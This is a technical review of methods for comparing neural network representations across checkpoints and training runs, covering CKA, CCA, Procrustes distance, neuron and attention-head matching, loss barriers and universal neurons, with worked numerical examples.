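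In the rotation example, SVCCA again gives 1. In the replacement example, $10u$ accounts for $400/404$ of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA discards $v$ and $w$ and gives a score of 1, although one of the two units is entirely different. If the large unit were $9u$ at both checkpoints, its share would be 98.8%, SVCCA would keep both directions, and the score would be 0.5. Like the CCA score, the SVCCA score does not change under linear transformations, but only while the set of retained directions stays the same.

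### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs instead of units. Its linear version starts with the table $XX^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations on inputs $i$ and $j$. It builds the same table for $Y$ and computes the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each as one long vector. This can also be written in terms of units:

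$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$.

In the rotation example, $Y = XR$ for a matrix $R$ with $RR^\top = I$. It follows that $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, and CKA is exactly 1. In the replacement example, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 400 and 4 on the diagonal, while the only non-zero entry of $Y^\top X$ is 400. The result is

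$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{400^2 + 4^2} = \frac{160{,}000}{160{,}016} \approx 0.9999.$$

Kornblith and colleagues show where this insensitivity comes from. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the response patterns of the two layers' principal components, scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along them. Then

$$\mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot b_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(a_i\cdot b_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

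where the CCA score is the average of the squared correlations. CKA is CCA with each pair of components weighted by its variances. In the replacement example the unchanged pair has weight $400 \times 400$ and the replaced pair $4 \times 4$, which is 10,000 times less.

CKA gives the same score when activations are rotated, reflected or rescaled as a whole, but not when individual directions are stretched. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training itself is sensitive to stretching and that networks with different random seeds develop similar large principal components. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common operation in image networks, stretches directions and changes how a network behaves, so it is unclear that a measure should ignore stretching.

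The choice suits the residual stream, which we can rotate but generally not stretch. It suits ReLU neurons less well, because we can rescale them without changing the network's function. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and we scale one of them up tenfold, CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.20, while CCA is still 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

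Procrustes distance measures how far apart the layers remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the recipe for layers of equal width. Centre $X$ and $Y$ and divide each by its Frobenius norm. Compute the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$, and set $R = UV^\top$. The squared distance is

$$\|X - YR\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i,$$

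where the $\sigma_i$ are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. The sum of the $\sigma_i$ serves as a similarity score between 0 and 1.

With this normalisation, Procrustes is unaffected by the same transformations as CKA, but it gives less weight to large directions. In the replacement example the similarity is $400/404 \approx 0.990$, so losing the small unit lowers the similarity about 100 times as much as under CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains the difference. When one principal component changes, CKA changes in proportion to the square of that component's variance, while a measure closely related to Procrustes changes in proportion to the variance itself.

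### Principal angles between subspaces

Principal angles compare two subspaces of the same space. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two new vectors, each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its subspace. If the columns of $U$ and the columns of $U'$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

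CCA is a special case. Each unit's responses to $n$ inputs form a vector with $n$ entries, and the vectors for all the units in a layer span a subspace. The canonical correlations between two layers are the cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces. In the replacement example, the angles are 0° and 90°.

For claims about components, the more useful subspaces are those in activation space, such as the plane that a concept occupies at each of two checkpoints. Principal angles do not depend on the choice of axes within each plane or on how much the activations vary along those axes. Unlike CKA, they are sensitive to a rotation of one checkpoint's whole activation space, so they require shared coordinates, which checkpoints of one training run have but separately trained networks do not. For one-dimensional subspaces, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between two directions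 (up to sign).

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. If each subspace is the span of a set of coordinate axes, this sum is the number of shared axes. They also compare the score with the average for random subspaces, which is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ out of 64 for two 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream.

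They used the score to measure how strongly the output of one attention head feeds into later heads, and compared it with an older score that gives more weight to directions in which the weight matrices are large. The two scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. Whether a score weighted directions by size therefore largely determined which pairs looked most closely related.

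| Measure | What it ignores | Rotation example | Replacement example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | any invertible linear transformation | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | the same, if the retained directions stay the same | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, overall size | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation, reflection, overall size | 1 | 0.990 |
| Principal angles between response subspaces | choice of axes and variance within each subspace | 0°, 0° | 0°, 90° |

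### Training dynamics and the search for matching layers

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study how layers change during training. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and at many points in training compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for those at the very top. Raghu and colleagues concluded that networks converge from the bottom up.

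The score averages over directions, so it shows that a layer's units already spanned nearly the same set of responses as at the end of training. Individual units could still have been changing which responses they produced within that set, as in the rotation example.

Raghu and colleagues also tried an intervention called Freeze Training, in which they stopped updating the lowest layer early in training, then the next, and so on. This saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. The result shows that the early layers were good enough to build on, but not that they would have stopped changing, because the later layers could adapt to whatever the frozen ones computed.

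Two years later, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for the measures. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Measure | Layers identified correctly |
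|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. CKA's success helped make it the usual choice, but its margin over the other measures was specific to these networks. On transformers, Kornblith and colleagues found that all the measures did better than chance, and that CCA with squared correlations was among the best. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth perform the same function. This is plausible for networks that differ only in their seed, but the test cannot confirm it.

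Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should give small distances between networks that differ only in their seed, and large distances when a representation loses information that matters. PWCCA failed the first requirement on BERT, an early transformer language model. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of a single model.

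To test the second requirement, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). With Procrustes, they had to delete about 85%, which lowered the probe's accuracy to 70%, and with PWCCA about 55%, which lowered it to 75%. PWCCA required the fewest deletions even though its distance between seeds was large, but its failure on the first requirement makes it hard to use across seeds. Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes as a compromise.

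### Bias from having too few inputs

CKA can be high for unrelated representations. The dot product of an input's activations with themselves is never negative, so the diagonals of the two tables always agree to some extent. This raises CKA most when there are few inputs, because the diagonal is then a large part of each table.

The size of the effect depends on how many directions the activations effectively use. A standard estimate is $\gamma = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and close to 1 if one direction has almost all of it. For two independent sets of Gaussian activations, the expected CKA is roughly

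$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/\gamma_X)(1 + n/\gamma_Y)}}.$$

If both layers spread their variance equally over 768 dimensions and we use 768 inputs, this is 0.5. With 7,680 inputs it is 0.09.

The bias can also create a false trend within one training run, even though the number of units stays the same. Suppose a layer effectively uses 20 dimensions early in training and 200 at the end, and we compare each checkpoint with the final one on 1,000 inputs. The chance level then rises from 0.06 to 0.17 during training.

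Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify another source of inflated similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be larger by chance, which makes them look more alike.

Their correction works for any measure. It shuffles the inputs of one network so that the rows no longer correspond, recomputes the score, and repeats this, for example, 200 times. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The correction then rescales the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A score of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.4. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be a maximum over layers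 too.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed at about 0.85 for a measure based only on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes how much this contrast between measures proves. The distances between inputs can have the same order in two models but differ in size, which can make CKA low. The contrast may also depend on how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum over layers.

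Another correction, debiased CKA, changes the estimator by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centring to match. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation or shuffling its correspondence with another raised ordinary CKA, when it should have lowered it. Debiased CKA did not rise in these tests.

Debiased CKA has the opposite problem if researchers record only some of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the expected score is then the true one multiplied by about

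$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}},$$

where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded units. With 200 recorded units and 300 effective dimensions on each side, two populations with a true CKA of 1 score only 0.40. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the loss to principal components that point in the wrong direction when units are few, and propose a way to estimate the original overlap. Chun and colleagues instead correct the estimator by leaving out comparisons of a unit with itself. Both problems are serious for brain recordings. Someone studying an artificial network can usually read every unit and avoid them.

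Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no correction can completely remove CKA's bias. They recommend the squared distance between the two tables of dot products, which has an unbiased estimator. The variance of that estimator is at most a constant times $D\epsilon + \epsilon^2$, where $D$ is the true squared distance and $\epsilon = 1/n + 1/m$ for $n$ inputs and $m$ units in each sample. This rate does not get worse for complicated inputs such as photographs.

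This distance has two drawbacks for stability claims. It isn't normalised, so a layer whose activations merely grow during training will seem to change. Xiong and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping, the usual way of estimating its uncertainty, is unreliable when the true distance is near zero, which is when someone would want to claim that nothing changed. They suggest a permutation test instead.

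### Large directions, outliers and the choice of inputs

Using more inputs does not fix the fault in the replacement example, because CKA is insensitive to directions with little variance even when we know its exact value. This matters for trained networks because their variance is spread unevenly across directions. When Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the networks agreed on only about ten directions, the number of classes in the dataset. A high CKA score between those layers mainly reflects how the networks separate the classes.

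In transformers, the few extreme coordinates of the residual stream can have the same effect as $10u$. So can a single unusual input, if it produces very large activations in both networks. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) cites work by Davari and colleagues, who drove CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computed. Researchers can check for this problem by removing the largest components or the most extreme inputs and recomputing the score.

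The choice of inputs can also change the result. If one checkpoint has units $u$ and $v$ and another has $u$ and $w$, without the factor of 10, CKA over all four inputs is 0.5. But on inputs 1 and 2 alone, $v$ and $w$ are identical and $u$ is constant, so CKA is 1. On inputs 3 and 4 alone, $v$ and $w$ are exact opposites, and CKA is also 1 because it ignores reflections. If the first two inputs were English and the last two French, comparing the checkpoints separately in each language would show no change.

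Khaous and Wisniewski measured this effect in speech models. They tested how well 27 representations captured the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages, using a close relative of CKA that correlates tables of distances. Speech models trained on audio scored 0.0545 higher than simple spectral features. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels fixed, changed this gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels had almost no effect. The ranking of the models was still reliable, but comparisons between languages were not.

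For checkpoints, the remedy is to choose the inputs before looking at the scores and to repeat the comparison on other samples. Part of the similarity between two networks can also come from the inputs. For example, both networks may treat two photographs as alike because the photographs have nearly the same pixels. Gröger and colleagues mention a method by Cui and colleagues that removes this part of the similarity.

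### Different verdicts on the same models

A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the measure's noise floor, which is the score it gives when nothing relevant has changed. CKA is exactly 1 for two copies of one checkpoint on the same inputs, so researchers usually estimate the floor from different samples of inputs or from networks that should be equivalent.

The floor for separately trained networks depends on their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained networks of the same design on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between the representations that two such networks learn. If $S$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $\alpha > 1$ is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension, the correlation is

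$$\rho^* = \frac{S}{S + 1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

With equal signal and noise, it is 0.9 for $\alpha = 10$, 0.5 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.09 for $\alpha = 1.1$. It rises again for $\alpha$ well below 1. Nonlinear networks and real images gave the same pattern, with the least agreement near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data. Umar and Laio measured agreement by whether inputs close together in one network were also close together in the other, because they considered CKA and SVCCA unsuitable for strongly curved representations. A low score between two seeds may therefore come from noisy data. Better accuracy did not always go with closer agreement.

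*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses a floor of this kind to study machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. The paper compares image classifiers made to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with ten networks trained from scratch without that class. On images of the forgotten class, the retrained networks had CKA scores of about 0.78 to 0.84 with each other. Compared with those networks, a model unlearned with the SCRUB method scored 0.517 and one unlearned with POUR-P scored 0.627. Neither unlearned model classified any of these images correctly, which suggested complete forgetting, but both CKA scores were well below the range for retrained networks.

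When Yong and colleagues repeated the comparison with SVCCA instead of CKA, the unlearned models looked closer to a retrained network. This was mainly because retrained networks scored lower against each other, which narrowed the gap between their scores and those of the unlearned models. They preferred CKA because it finds more consistent relationships between networks with different seeds. That is a good reason to use CKA to detect a departure from retraining, but it does not establish that CKA measures how much a model has forgotten.

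Linear probes suggest that a model closer to the retrained network in CKA may not have forgotten more about the removed class. POUR-P was closer to the retrained network in CKA than SCRUB was, but a linear probe trained on POUR-P's activations recognised 83% of the images of the forgotten class, compared with 46% for SCRUB and 45% for the retrained network. A CKA score therefore cannot replace a probe for testing whether a model still holds the information.

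### What follows from a high score

If linear CKA is exactly 1, the two layers' tables of dot products are proportional, so on the inputs used, one layer's activations are a rotated or reflected and rescaled copy of the other's. The layers then carry the same information, and every linear probe for one has an exact equivalent for the other. A perfect CCA score implies something similar if there are many more inputs than units, except that the copy may also be stretched by different amounts in different directions.

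Real scores are below 1, so they support a weaker conclusion. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity, so most of the variance in one layer matches the other after a suitable rotation. If the score is also well above chance and stable when the inputs change, it supports the claim that the layer's large-scale organisation of those inputs has persisted. The score can't show that the rest of the network uses the two layers in the same way. Showing that requires an intervention, such as transplanting activations through a learned map.

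These results for whole layers and subspaces do not extend to a single unit or direction. Suppose a monitor flags an input when the first unit in the rotation example exceeds 0.5. It flags inputs 1 and 2 at the earlier checkpoint but only input 1 at the later one, although CKA is 1. In the replacement example, a monitor with the same threshold on the second unit flags inputs 1 and 3 before the change and inputs 1 and 4 after it, although CKA is 0.9999.

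Replacing a unit can also leave CKA almost unchanged when the units are equally large. If a layer has 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance and training replaces $k$ of them with unrelated ones, CKA is $1 - k/768$, so replacing one unit lowers it to 0.9987. On the classes that the models were meant to remember, the retrained networks of Yong and colleagues had CKA scores between 0.914 and 0.936 with each other. If the noise floor for a 768-unit layer were also 0.022 wide, training could replace 16 units and lower the score by only 0.021.

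CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance all give the same score if we shuffle the columns of $Y$, so the score contains no information about which unit in one layer corresponds to which unit in the other. A larger sample or a better estimator would not change this. Finding the correspondence requires a procedure that pairs the units one by one.

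## Pairing individual neurons and attention heads

To pair the units of two layers, researchers first build a table of similarities, with a row for each unit of one checkpoint and a column for each unit of the other. An entry might be the correlation between two units' activations on the same inputs, or the dot product of their weights. Researchers then usually solve the assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity.

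A tempting shortcut is to work greedily: take the largest entry, cross out its row and column, and repeat. Suppose one checkpoint has units A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and their correlations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The greedy method pairs A1 with B1 at 0.9, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6.

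The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all $n!$ of them. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes every pairing's total by the same amount and leaves the best pairing unchanged. In the example, we first subtract each similarity from 0.9, so that the best pairing has the smallest total. This gives rows (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). Subtracting the smallest entry of each row gives (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.7), and doing the same for each column gives (0, 0) and (0, 0.6). The pairing A1–B2, A2–B1 now has a total of 0, and no pairing can have a lower one. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction before the zeros allow a complete pairing.

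The optimal matching does not pair A1 with B1, even though they are the most similar pair in the table. If these were two checkpoints of one training run, unit 1's correlation between them would be 0.9, yet the matching would make it look as if units 1 and 2 had swapped places. The algorithm also matches every unit, including any that has no counterpart. To make a claim about a single pair, researchers therefore have to check that pair's similarity, compare it with the alternatives, and discard the pair if its similarity is no higher than chance.

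Other rules produce different pairings from the same table. One, mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Another pairs each unit in the first checkpoint with its best match in the second, even if several units share the same match.

| Rule | Pairs in the example |
|---|---|
| Greedy | A1–B1, A2–B2 |
| Best total, one-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1 |
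| Best match for each unit of A | A1–B1, A2–B1 |

### Splits, duplicates and unequal layers

One-to-one pairing works badly when one network uses two units for what the other does with one. Theus and colleagues point out that this can happen without any change in function. A ReLU neuron or an attention head can split into two weaker copies whose outputs add up to the original's. One-to-one pairing then matches one copy with the original and the other with an unrelated unit.

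Matching each unit independently solves this problem but can hide a loss. In the example, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, so both seem to have survived, although B1 may perform only one of their functions. The result also depends on which network the matching starts from.

Layers of different widths have no one-to-one pairing. For these, Khosla and Williams proposed soft matching in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). It divides each unit's weight among several partners. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) writes the score as the largest possible value of

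$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between units $i$ and $j$, and $T$ is a table of non-negative shares. Each row of $T$ must sum to $1/N_X$ and each column to $1/N_Y$, where $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the widths of the layers. The score is an average correlation, weighted by the shares.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, and a wider layer has two copies of the first and one of the second. Each unit in the narrow layer has a share of 1/2, and each unit in the wide layer must receive 1/3. The first unit's share is split between its two copies, with 1/3 going to one and 1/6 to the other. The second unit's copy receives 1/3, but the remaining 1/6 has to go to the second copy of the first unit, which is uncorrelated with the second unit. The score is 5/6, although every unit has a perfect counterpart in the other layer.

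Soft matching does not help find splits between two checkpoints of one model. Their layers have equal width, and *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the best solution in that case is an ordinary one-to-one pairing. Free choice is better for this task, and running it in both directions shows which units share a partner.

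### Matching on activations or on weights

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, compared ways to pair the neurons of separately trained networks, which is necessary because training can put the same neuron at any position. For activation matching, they stored each layer's activations in matrices $Z^A$ and $Z^B$, with one row per neuron, and looked for the permutation $P$ that minimises $\|Z^A - PZ^B\|_F^2$. Reordering the rows of $Z^B$ does not change its size, so this is the same as maximising

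$$\langle P,\; Z^A (Z^B)^\top\rangle_F,$$

the sum of the entries of $Z^A(Z^B)^\top$ that $P$ selects. This is an assignment problem for each layer, with dot products as similarities. Dot products favour neurons with large activations and correlations do not, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that both worked equally well for merging networks.

Weight matching needs no data. It assumes that two neurons correspond if their incoming and outgoing weights are similar. The difficulty is that the incoming weights of a neuron in layer 2 are listed in the order of the neurons in layer 1, so we can compare them only after pairing layer 1. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that solving all the layers together is NP-hard once there are at least two hidden layers, and settled for an approximation:

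1. Start with every layer in its existing order.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and hold the pairings of the layers on either side fixed.
3. Build the table $W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B$. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights.
4. Solve the assignment problem for this table and update $P_\ell$.
5. Go through the layers in random order until no pairing changes.

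The procedure always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but not necessarily at the best solution.

Consider again the network whose two neurons have incoming weights $(1,-1)$ and $(0,2)$ and outgoing weights 3 and 1, and its copy with the neurons swapped. There is only one hidden layer, so one step is enough:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 9 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 11 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

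Pairing by label scores 2, and the crossed pairing scores 16, so weight matching recovers the swap.

### The loss barrier

To test a pairing, Ainsworth and colleagues reordered network B to match network A and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\pi(\Theta_B))\big),$$

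where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the weights and $\pi$ is the reordering. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the loss peaks at 0.9 between them, the barrier is 0.7.

Averaging two networks without aligning them first can ruin the result, even when both compute the same function. In the example above, averaging the network with its swapped copy gives two identical neurons with incoming weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and outgoing weight 2. On the input $(1,1)$, both originals output 2, but the average outputs 4. After alignment, the average is the original network.

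On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, matching neurons by either their weights or their activations removed the barrier between separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for residual networks that were much wider than usual, but not for those of standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also learned the permutation by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network, which gave slightly lower barriers but took far more computation.

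A low barrier shows that we can merge the networks, but the paired neurons may still do different jobs. Suppose network A has neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and outputs their sum, and network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. All inputs are positive. If we pair the neurons by label, which is the wrong pairing, the networks on the line between A and B compute

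$$\big[(1-\lambda)x_1 + \lambda x_2\big] + \big[\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2\big] = x_1 + x_2.$$

The barrier is zero even though the first neuron responds to $x_1$ in A and to $x_2$ in B, so ablating it removes a different input from the sum in each network. The correct pairing also has a zero barrier, so the test does not distinguish the two pairings. In a real network, a wrong pair among thousands of neurons may also change the loss too little to notice.

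A high barrier is equally hard to interpret. The search may have missed a good permutation, since there are far too many to rule them all out, as Ainsworth and colleagues note. The averaging itself may also be responsible, because activations can lose much of their variance in an averaged network even after alignment. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) mention this problem in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, along with a method called REPAIR that corrects it by recalibrating the activations.

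A third network, C, provides a better check on whether paired neurons are the same component. If neuron 5 of A corresponds to neuron 9 of C, and neuron 9 of C to neuron 2 of B, then neuron 5 of A should correspond to neuron 2 of B. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) aligned A and B separately with C and then measured the barrier between A and B. It was much higher than after direct alignment, although it shrank as the networks got wider. At least some of the pairings obtained through C must therefore have differed from the direct ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithms may be the cause.

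Crisostomi avoids the inconsistency by aligning all the networks with one shared ordering, so that any chain of pairings that returns to its starting network ends at the neuron it started from. This makes it easier to merge many models. But the method guarantees consistency, so consistency is no longer evidence that the pairs are right.

### Where weight matching fails

Ainsworth and colleagues could not find low barriers between networks early in training. Sharma and colleagues investigated why, mainly with VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. When they matched weights at the same point in two runs, the method failed before about epoch 80. But when they computed the permutation at the end of training and applied it to earlier checkpoints, the barrier, measured in classification error, was only 3–8% throughout, compared with about 70% for trained networks without alignment.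 A usable pairing therefore existed long before weight matching could find it. (The test says little about the first steps of training, when all the networks are close to guessing and there is hardly any accuracy to lose.)

The same happened with sparse networks, which the researchers had made by pruning most of the weights over several rounds. Matching the sparse networks directly left a higher barrier than reusing the permutation from their dense originals.

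Both failures may occur because weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Removing the smallest weights before matching made no difference, but removing the same number at random made the result worse. Weight matching also started working earlier in training for layers near the input than for later layers. Activation matching was usually more robust, although neither method was always better.

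These results suggest pairing neurons at the final checkpoint and using the same pairing at earlier ones when comparing two runs at many checkpoints. This is possible because training never reorders the neurons within a run. But it assumes that the pairing did not change, so it can't show that two neurons corresponded early in training. Showing that requires comparing their activations at the early checkpoints.

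Horioka and colleagues show why success on shuffled copies of a network is not enough to validate a matching method. They used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), small networks that each store a three-dimensional scene. Weight matching recovered every neuron when one network was a shuffled copy of the other. Between separately trained networks, where no true pairing is known, it performed much worse. They measured the image quality of the network halfway between the two, in decibels, where higher is better:

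| Method | Quality at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

They blame weight matching for fixing definite pairs early, because a mistake in one layer then distorts the table for the next. Their method starts with a soft pairing and gradually sharpens it.

### Weight matching in transformers

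In a transformer, a neuron's incoming weights form a direction in the residual stream. If two networks' streams are rotated relative to each other, neurons that compute the same thing can have very different weights. Theus and colleagues therefore estimate one rotation for the whole stream by solving a Procrustes problem on the weights that connect to it. They then pair the neurons in the rotated coordinates. Activation matching doesn't need this step for neurons, because rotating the stream leaves their activations unchanged.

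For attention heads, Theus and colleagues set the cost of pairing head $i$ with head $j$, after the rotation, to

$$\|QK_i^A - QK_j^B\|_F^2 + \|OV_i^A - OV_j^B\|_F^2,$$

where $QK$ and $OV$ are the matrix products that determine where a head attends and what it copies. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the cheapest pairing within each layer. Two heads that attend to the same tokens but copy different information have a high cost, as they should.

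Theus and colleagues also train the rotation and the pairings directly to reduce the task loss, starting from the result of weight matching. They found that soft pairings, which mix several neurons, can improve the merged model further. But soft pairings don't preserve the network's function exactly, and optimising the merged model's loss can pair units that do different jobs if doing so lowers the loss. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks.

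### How many neurons have a counterpart

Even the best pairing of two layers may contain few good pairs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how few there were among five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other models and averaged the four values.

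With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by chance. A neuron may also correlate with many directions in another model because the two layers carry similar information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation and replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them. They subtracted this baseline correlation and called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 would qualify only if its baseline was below 0.3.

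In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Universal neurons were rarely active and usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular word, for example, and others to a comma in the previous position. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a universal neuron that responded to it.

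The low percentages mean that, for most neurons, a search for a single counterpart in another run will fail. The models may still have learned the same things, because the same information can be spread over different mixtures of neurons in each, as with the rotated layers that CKA scores as identical.

Even a high correlation can overstate how similar two neurons are. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons that responded to the token marking the start of a text. Few of these duplicates had nearly identical weights. One explanation they offer is that the neurons agree on common inputs but also respond to different rare ones, which hardly affect a correlation over 100 million tokens. A claim about rare inputs, such as requests for dangerous information, requires measuring the correlation on those inputs.

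Gurnee and colleagues left open whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that the share of neurons with a counterpart falls as models grow. They compared language models of similar size from different families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and counted mutual nearest neighbours over about 10 million tokens. The count grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

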